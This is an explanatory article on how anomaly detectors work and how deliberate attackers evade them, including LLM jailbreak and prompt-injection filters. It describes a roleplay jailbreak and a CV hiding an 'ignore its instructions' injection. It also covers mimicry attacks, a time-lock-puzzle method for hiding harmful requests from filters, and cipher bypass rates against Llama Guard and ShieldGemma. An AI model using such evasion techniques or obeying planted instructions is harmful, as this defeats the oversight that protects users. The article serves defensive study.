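# Outlier Detection Against Deliberately Disguised Malicious Inputs

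## How anomaly detectors work and what they assume about an attacker

Anomaly detection, or outlier detection, is the search for observations that do not fit a normal pattern. Card companies use it to spot stolen cards, factories to spot failing machines, and network operators to spot intruders. Statisticians were defining "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century, and in 1986 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed watching for unusual activity to catch people breaking into computers. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to the text that people send to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

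An anomaly detector learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Nobody has to list the attacks in advance, so the detector can in principle catch a new kind of attack. But an attacker can study ordinary activity too. A thief who knows that a bank looks for large transfers can send small ones, whereas a worn bearing vibrates regardless of whether anyone is measuring it. The standard methods rest on assumptions that suit mechanical faults much better than deliberate attacks.

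### From an input to an alarm

Suppose a company's employees download files from a shared server, and its security team wants to detect when an outsider is using an employee's password. The team must first choose features, which are the numbers the detector uses to represent each session. If it chooses only minutes connected and megabytes downloaded, the detector will miss a theft that leaves both numbers looking ordinary, even if a person watching the session would find it odd.

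Next comes the baseline, the detector's learned picture of normal data. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, treat normal behaviour as a probability distribution with density $p^+(x)$ and define the anomalies as the inputs where that density is low:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

The true density of something like office downloads is unknown, so the team estimates it from past sessions. Those sessions are usually unlabeled, and a few may be undetected thefts, which the estimate then counts as normal. An attacker can cause this on purpose by gradually training the system to treat illegitimate activity as routine. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists this as a known problem with anomaly detection.

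The detector then scores each new session by how far it departs from the baseline. If the score crosses a threshold, the company might cut the connection, ask for a second password, or queue the session for an analyst. The choice of response affects how much trouble a false alarm causes and what an attacker learns. A thief learns something from a dropped connection but nothing from being quietly queued for review.

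The anomalies a detector can catch also depend on what it counts as one input. A 100-megabyte download may be ordinary at three in the afternoon but strange at three in the morning. Ten 10-megabyte downloads may each be ordinary but unusual as a series. Ruff and colleagues call the first a contextual anomaly and the second a group anomaly. The two-number detector misses both because it ignores the time of day and scores each session separately.

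### Two scores, worked through

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of the normal data, after allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features move together. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on language models, gives it as

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of feature values for the input $x$, $\mu$ is the average of those lists over the normal data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. With only two features the formula shrinks. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances from the average in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation, then

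$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose sessions on the file server average 30 minutes and 60 megabytes, with standard deviations of 10 minutes and 20 megabytes, and a correlation of 0.9 because people who stay longer download more. A thief takes 100 megabytes in 10 minutes. That is two standard deviations below average on time and two above on data, so $d^2 = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80$ and the score is about 8.9. An employee who takes 100 megabytes over 50 minutes is also two standard deviations from average on each feature, but in the direction in which sessions normally vary, so $d^2 = (4 - 7.2 + 4)/0.19 \approx 4.2$ and the score is 2.05. Straight-line distance would rate the two sessions as equally odd, which is why practitioners prefer Mahalanobis distance. The thief can use the same calculation to find that staying connected for another 40 minutes would lower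 the score for the same download to 2.05.

For text, the features are usually an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With so many features, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For 1,000 features it has 500,500 separate entries, and a modest sample of normal text is too small to estimate many of them reliably. *Revisiting JBShield* uses a standard correction, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler and more stable matrix.

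Perplexity works differently. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and the model's own training text serves as the baseline. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. For $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the four tokens of a short sentence get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Replacing the last token with a fragment of random characters that has probability 1/2,048 raises the perplexity to 16.

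Averaging can hide a short burst of nonsense, though. A hundred tokens at a perplexity of 4 followed by ten at 2,048 have an overall perplexity of about 7. Some detectors therefore compute perplexity over short windows of the text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) includes this variant as a baseline in its tests. Both methods measure only how unusual the text is as language, so a fluent, correctly spelled request for something forbidden scores lower than a harmless message full of typing errors.

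Other common scores use nearest-neighbour distance, isolation forests or autoencoders. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an input to the closest few normal examples, which helps when normal data form several clumps and a single average would fall between them. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to isolate an input. Unusual inputs need few. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the size of the error is the score, although Ruff and colleagues warn that autoencoders rebuild some anomalies well.

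### Where the threshold goes

A security team seldom has enough attacks to place the threshold by looking at them. It decides instead what share of harmless inputs it is willing to flag, the false-positive budget $\alpha$, and reads the threshold off a set $C$ of harmless inputs. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, simplified a little,

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

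where $s(x)$ is the score and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 harmless sessions, the threshold is the score that 990 of them do not exceed. The inputs that score at or below it make up the acceptance region, the set of everything the detector lets through.

If the sessions on the file server follow a bell curve in both features, a 1% budget puts the Mahalanobis threshold at about 3.0. The hasty thief, at 8.9, sets off the alarm, but the patient one, at 2.05, does not. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the patient thief would also flag the roughly 12% of honest sessions that score above 2.05.

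The threshold is also only as reliable as the harmless data used to set it. When Tehabsim and colleagues used curated instructions to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Small samples make the threshold noisy as well. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% false-alarm rate, the two or three highest scores determine it.

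A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a summary that does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

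A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when its budget is small. Suppose every attack scores above 90% of harmless inputs and below the remaining 10%. The AUROC is then 0.90, but the detector catches nothing at a 1% budget. Tehabsim and colleagues report a similar real case, in which the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on one attack type but caught only 11% of those attacks at a 5% budget.

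### Detectors built with and without attacks

The detectors described so far are all unsupervised, meaning that their builders used no labelled attacks. A recent example for language models is T3, from *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). T3 starts from about 40,000 safe prompts. Three embedding models embed each new prompt, and for each model T3 takes four measurements of how the prompt is positioned relative to its neighbours. It then checks whether the resulting twelve numbers resemble those from safe prompts.

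A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of both harmless inputs and attacks. This usually works better than anomaly detection if the labelled attacks are representative of future ones. Ruff and colleagues doubt that they often are, because no training set could cover "anything not normal". A classifier is most likely to miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. Signature detection, the older practice of matching activity against a list of known attacks, has this weakness to a greater degree. An anomaly detector is instead most likely to miss attacks that resemble harmless data.

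Many systems combine the two. MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues examine, compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts and passes the pattern of neighbours to an isolation forest. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar only when it is far from both, so a flagged prompt is new but not necessarily dangerous. A technique called Outlier Exposure trains a detector on large amounts of unrelated material, such as Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for anomalies. When reading test results, it is useful to check whether the detector used such data, because a hybrid may catch an attack due to a similar one in its reference set rather than a general ability to recognise abnormal inputs.

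### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose, though, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. It catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009$$

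An analyst working through the alarms would find one attack in about 112.

Axelsson made this calculation standard in intrusion detection, using even less favorable figures. In Axelsson's example, a small installation writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. At the stricter rate, improving detection from 70% to 100% raises the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be, and found that the anomaly detectors published at the time had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

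Axelsson acknowledged guessing the number of intrusions, and the evidence on how soon people stop trusting an alarm came from places like power stations and paper mills. Neither limitation changes the arithmetic. But how much trouble the false alarms cause depends on the response. Ten thousand alarms are a nuisance if each triggers a request for a second password, but unmanageable if each requires an investigation. In theory, a second check on the flagged requests also helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones.

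The assumption that detectors err independently is hard to justify when attackers disguise their requests, because a request that looks ordinary to one detector may well look ordinary to the next. The 90% detection rate can also fall. If attackers adapt until the detector flags only 10% of their requests, the analyst has to find 10 real alarms among the same 9,999 false ones.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

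One of the two kinds of attack on language models that matter here is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a newspaper's chatbot might refuse to reveal the answers to today's crossword, but give them when a user asks it to play a retired crossword editor fondly recalling today's grid, clue by clue.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and these divert it from its user's task. The user is the victim, or at least a bystander. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This works because the model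 receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this *indirect* prompt injection because it also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks that users type themselves.

Ganguly and colleagues say that adversarial prompts are "by definition" outside the normal distribution, because they must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for attacks that append strings of gibberish. It is much less obvious for the crossword editor, whose prompt is good English, or for the CV, since harmless documents are also full of instructions. Such a prompt might still be rare among the requests that a particular service receives, and a detector that works on meaning could catch it where perplexity would not. Whether these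 attacks look unusual therefore has to be tested rather than assumed by definition.

### What to ask about the attacker

A threat model states which attacker a defence is supposed to withstand. For a detector, it has to answer these questions:

- What does the attacker know about the detector? Perhaps nothing, perhaps what type it is, perhaps everything down to the threshold.
- Which features does the attacker control? The file thief decides how long to stay connected but cannot change the hours that the real employee usually works.
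- What must the attack preserve? The thief still needs the files. Malicious network traffic still has to be valid traffic, and a reworded jailbreak has to keep enough of its meaning to get the forbidden answer.
- How many tries does the attacker get? NIST reports that recent methods can fool a classifier in typically fewer than 1,000 queries, with no view of its inner workings.
- What does a failed try cost? A card thief may lose the card. Someone whose chatbot prompt fails can often just type another, although David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts and that a watchful operator can use the failures as an early warning.

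*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which studies images altered to fool a classifier, is the usual reference for classifying attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a copy on similar data, find inputs that evade the copy, and hope that they also evade the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows every parameter and can search directly for an input that passes the detector and still fools the classifier.

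This order is useful for testing because a detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker needs no further trial, and one that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge will also withstand one with limited knowledge. Tehabsim and colleagues state that they test only published jailbreaks, submitted by someone who doesn't try to evade the detector. According to NIST, the field has often been less careful, and defences that looked good against weak attackers have later failed against stronger ones.

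Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the design. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Designs get out because employees change jobs and customers take products apart, and a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. Axelsson made the same point about commercial intrusion detectors, whose makers cannot hope to hide the detection signatures from intruders.

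An anomaly detector has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. The closest candidate is its baseline, which describes how ordinary users behave. An attacker can observe that behavior or already knows it from being an ordinary user.

One objection is that real attackers usually know far less. NIST calls attacks without inside knowledge the most practical kind. It also cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 deliberately disguised pages among 4,600 that the detector was unsure about. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. So secrecy does delay attackers, and that may be enough where failed attempts are expensive, but nobody can say in advance how long the delay will last.

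None of these questions arises for an accidental deviation, such as a sensor fault, because the fault does not respond to the detector. A detector that caught 95% of such faults last year should catch about 95% next year, as long as the machine and its normal use stay the same.

Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods go further and implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. On that assumption, the chance of missing an anomaly equals the share of the space that the acceptance region fills, and the best detector has the smallest region for its budget. With ten features and a region that spans half the range of each, the detector would miss a random fault about once in 1,000 times. That figure does not apply to an attacker who chooses the input, because the attacker needs only one point inside the region from which the attack still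 works and can look for it among ordinary traffic, as the file thief did by staying connected for another forty minutes.

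## What theory says about detecting a disguised input

The file thief escaped detection by making a theft look more like ordinary work. Theorists have studied how closely an attacker can imitate ordinary behaviour, and whether a better detector could still tell the two apart. Most of their results favour the attacker, but they depend on assumptions about what the attacker can do, and those assumptions fit some attacks much better than others.

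### How much attacks and harmless inputs overlap

Suppose that harmless inputs follow a probability distribution $P$ and attacks follow a distribution $Q$. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of attempts to tell machine-written text from human writing, defines it as

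$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E \,\lvert P(E) - Q(E)\rvert$$

where $E$ can be any set of inputs. If 30% of harmless emails and 80% of malicious ones contain a link, the distance is at least 0.5, and some other set of emails may show a larger gap. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions that never produce the same input have a distance of 1.

This distance limits every detector. Whatever a detector computes, it ends up flagging some set of inputs $F$. Its true-positive rate is $Q(F)$ and its false-positive rate is $P(F)$, so

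$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = Q(F) - P(F) \le \max_E \,\lvert P(E) - Q(E)\rvert = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

A randomized detector is a mixture of detectors like this one, so the limit holds for it too. The best possible detector reaches the limit exactly by flagging every input that is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$.

Suppose, for example, that the scores of harmless inputs follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A 1% limit on false positives puts the threshold at 2.33. A fault that shifts the mean score to 4 then sets off the alarm about 95% of the time, while a disguised attack that shifts it only to 0.5 does so about 3% of the time. The total variation distance between two bell curves of this width whose means are $\delta$ apart is $2\Phi(\delta/2) - 1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. That gives about 0.95 for the fault and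 0.20 for the attack.

With a distance of 0.20 and the false-alarm rate capped at 1%, the detection rate could be as high as 21%, but the detector catches only 3% of attacks. The detection and false-alarm rates differ by the full 0.20 only at a threshold of 0.25, where the detector flags 60% of attacks and 40% of harmless inputs, which is more false alarms than most operators could tolerate.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a matching limit for the AUROC. As printed in *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), another survey, it is

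$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2$$

With a distance of 0.20, no detector can do better than 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55.

The distances in the example are between scores, and a score discards most of the information about an input, so the inputs themselves may be much further apart. The patient thief matched the normal pattern of minutes and megabytes but may have opened folders that the real employee never touches. A detector that also tracked folder access would have more evidence, though the attacker can then try to match that feature too.

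Detectors can also combine inputs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the distance between two distributions is above zero, the distance between batches of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the batches grow. In the example, the average of 64 scores has an eighth of the standard deviation of a single score. A shift of 0.5 therefore becomes four standard deviations, which makes 64 disguised attacks together as easy to detect as one fault.

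This works only if the detector knows which inputs belong together. An attacker can spread attacks over many accounts or mix them with ordinary requests. If one request in eight is an attack, a detector that averages scores needs about 4,096 requests from the account, 512 of them attacks, to do equally well. That may be enough to catch a slow theft, but it is too late if the first successful attack does the damage.

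### The attacker needs only one way through

A true-positive rate is an average over attacks, and nobody has to send an average attack. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe the attacker's problem with two sets. $A$ is the detector's acceptance region, and $M$ is the set of all inputs that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack is possible exactly when the two overlap:

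$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

This is true almost by definition. It is useful because it directs attention to the size of $M$, which people tend to underestimate.

An office might use a detector to check each person's daily log of doors opened by badge. The detector raises an alarm if someone opens two doors in a row that nobody has opened in that order in past logs. A thief wants to take a laptop from the storeroom and leave by the loading dock. Nobody has ever gone straight from the storeroom to the dock, so that route would set off the alarm. But people do go from the storeroom to the kitchen, and from the kitchen to the dock. If the thief stops in the kitchen on the way out, each pair of doors already appears in past logs, and the detector raises no alarm.

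Here $A$ contains every log made up of familiar pairs, and $M$ contains every log in which the storeroom comes before the dock, with anything in between. Suppose the company makes the detector flag anyone who goes from the kitchen to the dock. The thief can go through the lobby instead, or through the lobby and then the copy room. The thief has to find only one chain of familiar pairs that leads from the storeroom to the dock, so to be safe the company has to make sure there are none of any length.

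The detectors that Wagner and Soto studied record the system calls a program makes, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program and so on, and look for unfamiliar runs of six calls. An attacker can disguise an attack by padding it with calls that do nothing useful, such as trying to open a file that does not exist. The call fails, but the detectors Wagner and Soto knew of ignored whether calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding of this kind. An attacker can also reorder some calls, or replace one with another that has the same effect.

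In these systems, a simple automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can describe both $A$ and $M$. A computer can then quickly check whether $A$ and $M$ overlap and, if they do, produce an attack that will pass. Wagner and Soto used such a search to design an attack that a working detector would accept.

The more routes to a goal an attacker knows, the more likely one is to get past a detector. Suppose the detector blocks 99% of routes and the attacker knows 500. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. Real routes resemble one another, so their chances are not independent and the true figure for 500 would be lower, but an attacker with a computer can generate many more than 500.

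The attacker does not need to know all of $A$ either. Wagner and Soto point out that an attacker can examine several machines running the same software and keep only the behaviour common to all of them. This smaller set probably lies inside the target's acceptance region, and the attacker needs only one working attack within it.

An attacker who finds an input that evades the detector can send it every time, and a detector that does not change will then have a true-positive rate of zero. The total variation distance between malicious and harmless inputs may still be close to 1, because harmless users almost never send exactly that input. A high distance means only that some detector could catch these attacks, and the one in use may not. A defender who learns about the input can block it, which amounts to signature detection, and the attacker then has to look for another.

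### What a perfect baseline leaves open

Learning normal behaviour more accurately helps a defender separate $A$ from $M$ when $A$ is large only because the baseline is crude. But *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even exact knowledge of the normal distribution does not determine which inputs are anomalous.

Suppose that a website's harmless users wait between 1 and 10 seconds before each click, and that every waiting time in this range is equally likely. The density is the same throughout the range, so a detector that measures waiting time cannot rank one of these waits as more unusual than another. A second detector measures the same behaviour in clicks per second, which is one divided by the waiting time. Waits of 5 to 10 seconds, more than half of the total, now fall between 0.1 and 0.2, while waits of 1 to 2 seconds are spread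 between 0.5 and 1. The density is 100 times higher at the slow end than at the fast end, so with a 5% budget this detector flags the fastest clicks, those made after less than 1.45 seconds. A third detector uses the square of the waiting time and flags the slowest clicks, those made after more than 9.55 seconds.

All three detectors know the true distribution, and all three have the same information, since anyone can convert one measure into the others. They disagree because density means probability per unit, and a change of scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. If $y = f(x)$ is the new measure, its density is

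$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert f'(x)\rvert}$$

With several features, the same formula holds with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant in place of $f'(x)$.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost complete. Under mild conditions, for practically any ranking of the inputs, some reversible re-expression of the data makes the densities follow that ranking. With at least two features, a re-expression can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Some systems train a neural network to turn normal data into features that follow a standard bell curve. This result implies that the bell curve alone does not guarantee that anomalies will land in its tails.

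Their illustration is a picture made mostly of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. The black pixels vary over many shades and the white ones are nearly identical, so the rare white pixels are packed as densely in colour space as the common black ones. A density detector passes the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose features to confuse a detector. With sensible features, low density often coincides with what people find strange. But this depends on the judgment of whoever chose the features, and collecting more data will not supply that judgment.

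Text is a partial exception, because its tokens are discrete and have probabilities rather than densities. But someone still has to choose how to split the text into tokens, and that choice can change its perplexity. In the earlier example, four tokens with a combined probability of 1/256 had a perplexity of 4. If another model split the same sentence into eight tokens and gave it the same combined probability, the perplexity would be 2.

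One remedy is to divide the density of normal data by the density of some background distribution. Re-expressing the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The defender then has to choose the background, which means guessing what anomalies look like. Using plain density scoring amounts to guessing that they are spread evenly, and what counts as even depends on the scale the defender happened to pick. The best possible detector would use $Q$, the distribution of the attacks themselves, as the background, but the attacker chooses $Q$ and can change it.

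Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study the detection of backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. They prove that a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly, but knows nothing about the attacker's distribution $Q$, cannot work in general. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, there is always some case in which the detector does no better than tossing a coin, even when the total variation distance is close to 1.

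A simpler case shows why. Suppose harmless inputs are equally likely to be any of a million strings, and an attacker uses only 10,000 of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.99. A detector with the attacker's list would catch every attack while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. Averaged over all the lists the attacker might have used, a detector that flags 10,000 strings without the list would catch 1% of attacks, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

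The example assumes that any string can serve as an attack. Real attackers are limited to strings that achieve their goal, and a defender who knows something about that goal can look for signs of it. Pichler and colleagues therefore say that their theorem does not rule out success in specific cases. But the theorem does mean that a detector that works must rely on some assumption about attacks, whether or not its designers wrote it down.

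### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

None of this accounts for how much computing time a detector has. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that computing time limits what can be detected by a filter that reads each prompt before a language model does. Companies usually make such filters far smaller than the model to save time and money. A filter as powerful as the model would also be pointless, since the company could use it in place of the model.

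The attack hides a request in a form that the model has time to decode and the filter does not. Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner invented in 1996. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to solve it. In the standard version, the solver takes a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$, the product of two primes that only the sender knows.

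With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender can instead divide the exponent, $2^{10} = 1024$, by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ and use the remainder, 4, to get $2^4 = 16$. This saves little work here, but with primes hundreds of digits long and a trillion squarings, the sender still needs only a few thousand multiplications, while everybody else has to do the trillion squarings. Extra computers would not help much, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

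The whole attack has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle.
3. The attacker uses these bits to write an ordinary prompt. A program that generates text picks words at random: if "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely to come next, a 0 can select tea and a 1 coffee. Normally the bits come from a random source, but here they come from the previous step.
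4. The model works out the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. When the prompt is honest, the decryption almost never produces a harmful request, and the model answers the prompt as usual.

The disguised input could pass for a polite question about hot drinks. To detect it, the filter would have to distinguish the puzzle from random bits, which takes more time than the filter has.

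Let $t$ now stand for the model's running time. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 such that no filter running in much less than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps can do appreciably better than chance. Such a filter's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the attacker uses larger numbers in the puzzle. This holds for any source of harmless prompts with enough variety, provided the filter does not reject everything.

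The total variation distance between these attacks and honest prompts is close to 1, since a detector with unlimited time could solve the puzzles and identify nearly every attack. So attacks and harmless inputs can be statistically far apart even when no detector that is practical for the operator to run can distinguish them.

The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who do not know the primes. Nobody has proved this, though cryptographers have relied on it for decades. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Cryptographers have built others that might survive one, but the 2025 paper leaves open whether the proof works for every kind of puzzle. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions, in which the filter may run for any polynomial amount of time. These require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key of its own.

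The theorem shows that for any honest model, somebody could construct a malicious version that looks for puzzles and obeys what it finds inside them. It does not show that a given deployed model is open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof by presenting the result as applying to every filter and all future technology.

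Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to impose a filter on models it cannot inspect. The filter then has to work for every model, so one bad model is enough to refute a general guarantee. This argument is persuasive for a regulator who distrusts the developer, but it matters less to a company protecting a model that it trained itself without intending it to solve hidden puzzles.

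The theorem also gives no definite result for a filter that uses only somewhat less computation than the model. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model could run for a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million steps. Nobody has calculated the corresponding limit for a real filter and model. The theorem does not cover filters as powerful as the model or detectors that can examine the model's internal workings.

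Defenders can also exploit the need for variety by restricting inputs. A service that offers five buttons instead of a text box gives an attacker about 2.3 bits per prompt, far too few to hold a puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters on the model's answers, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. The newspaper whose chatbot must not reveal today's crossword answers can search each reply for them, at least as long as the replies are in plain English.

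Some evidence suggests that the gap in computing power also matters in practice. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the same work, reports a test of two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, first as they were and then in simple ciphers. Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, let through 34% of the plain prompts and 88% of those in a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. ShieldGemma, the other filter, let through 79% and 92%.

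These filters are trained classifiers, though. An anomaly detector based on perplexity would have a good chance of flagging enciphered text, because it looks like gibberish. The experiment therefore supports the claim that small filters fail to decode what large models can, but not that attackers can make such prompts look normal. The theorem shows the latter only for its specially built model.

### When disguise fails or costs too much

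These worst-case results show that a detector cannot be safe against every attacker, every goal or every model, but a particular defender may face a much easier problem. Suppose that every input in $M$ has some measurable property, and that at most 1% of harmless inputs have it. A detector that flags this property catches every attack, whatever the attacker knows, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. In the office example, the company could weigh people at the loading dock as they enter and leave. The thief's route through the building would no longer matter, because the thief has to carry the laptop out.

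*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) analyzes a case in which whether a disguised input can be detected depends on how large a change the attacker has to make. The data are $n$ independent numbers from a standard bell curve, treated as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. Nearly all such points lie about $\sqrt{n}$ from the origin, which is about 10 for 100 numbers.

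If a fault moves the point by 15 in a direction unrelated to the data, then by Pythagoras the point usually ends up about $\sqrt{10^2 + 15^2} \approx 18$ from the origin. Harmless data practically never lie that far out, so the fault is easy to detect. An attacker who sees the data first can also move the point by 15, but to a random place that is still 10 from the origin. The altered data then have almost exactly the same distribution as untouched data, so no test can reliably tell them apart, even if its designer knows the attacker's method.

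If normal inputs all lie about 10 from the origin, any two of them can be at most about 20 apart. An attacker who must move an input by 25 will therefore end up about 15 or more from the origin and be caught. An attacker who knows the data can hide a change large enough to expose an accidental fault, but only up to a limit set by the data. Real inputs seldom have such a simple shape, but the example shows why detection depends on how much the attack must change the input as well as on the attacker's skill.

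A detector can also do well by declining to answer when the evidence is inconclusive. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues that does this, and so needs no limit on how an attacker alters an input. Suppose it has to sort files by size, and we know that a single cut-off separates the safe files from the unsafe ones. In its training examples, every file below 10 megabytes was safe and every file above 12 was unsafe. Some cut-offs that fit these examples would classify an 11-megabyte file as safe and others as unsafe, so the defence abstains. All of them would classify a 5-megabyte file as safe, and the true cut-off is one of them, so that answer is right no matter who sent the file. This guarantee requires the true rule to be of a known and simple kind, which nobody can promise for harmful prompts.

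Even when an attacker can disguise an attack, the disguise may have drawbacks. At the pace of the patient thief, who took 100 megabytes in 50 minutes, stealing 50 gigabytes would take 500 sessions and about 417 hours online. Many short sessions would be quicker, but they would stand out to a detector that counts sessions. Wagner and Soto also mention that the program may be unable to resume its normal pattern after the malicious calls have run, so the attacker has to risk a late alarm or make the program freeze or crash. A late alarm would not prevent the harm, but the defender would learn from it that something had happened.

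Disguising an attack can make it unprofitable even if the detector doesn't catch it. Suppose a stolen card number costs $20 and works only once, because its owner notices the first strange charge. A purchase worth $900 to the thief gets past the bank's detector 1% of the time, so it brings in $9 on average. A purchase small enough to look ordinary nearly always gets through but is worth only $15. Neither covers the price of the card, so the thief loses money on average either way.

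More generally, if each attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and loses the attacker a further $L$ when it fails, then the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c + (1-p)L}{p}$$

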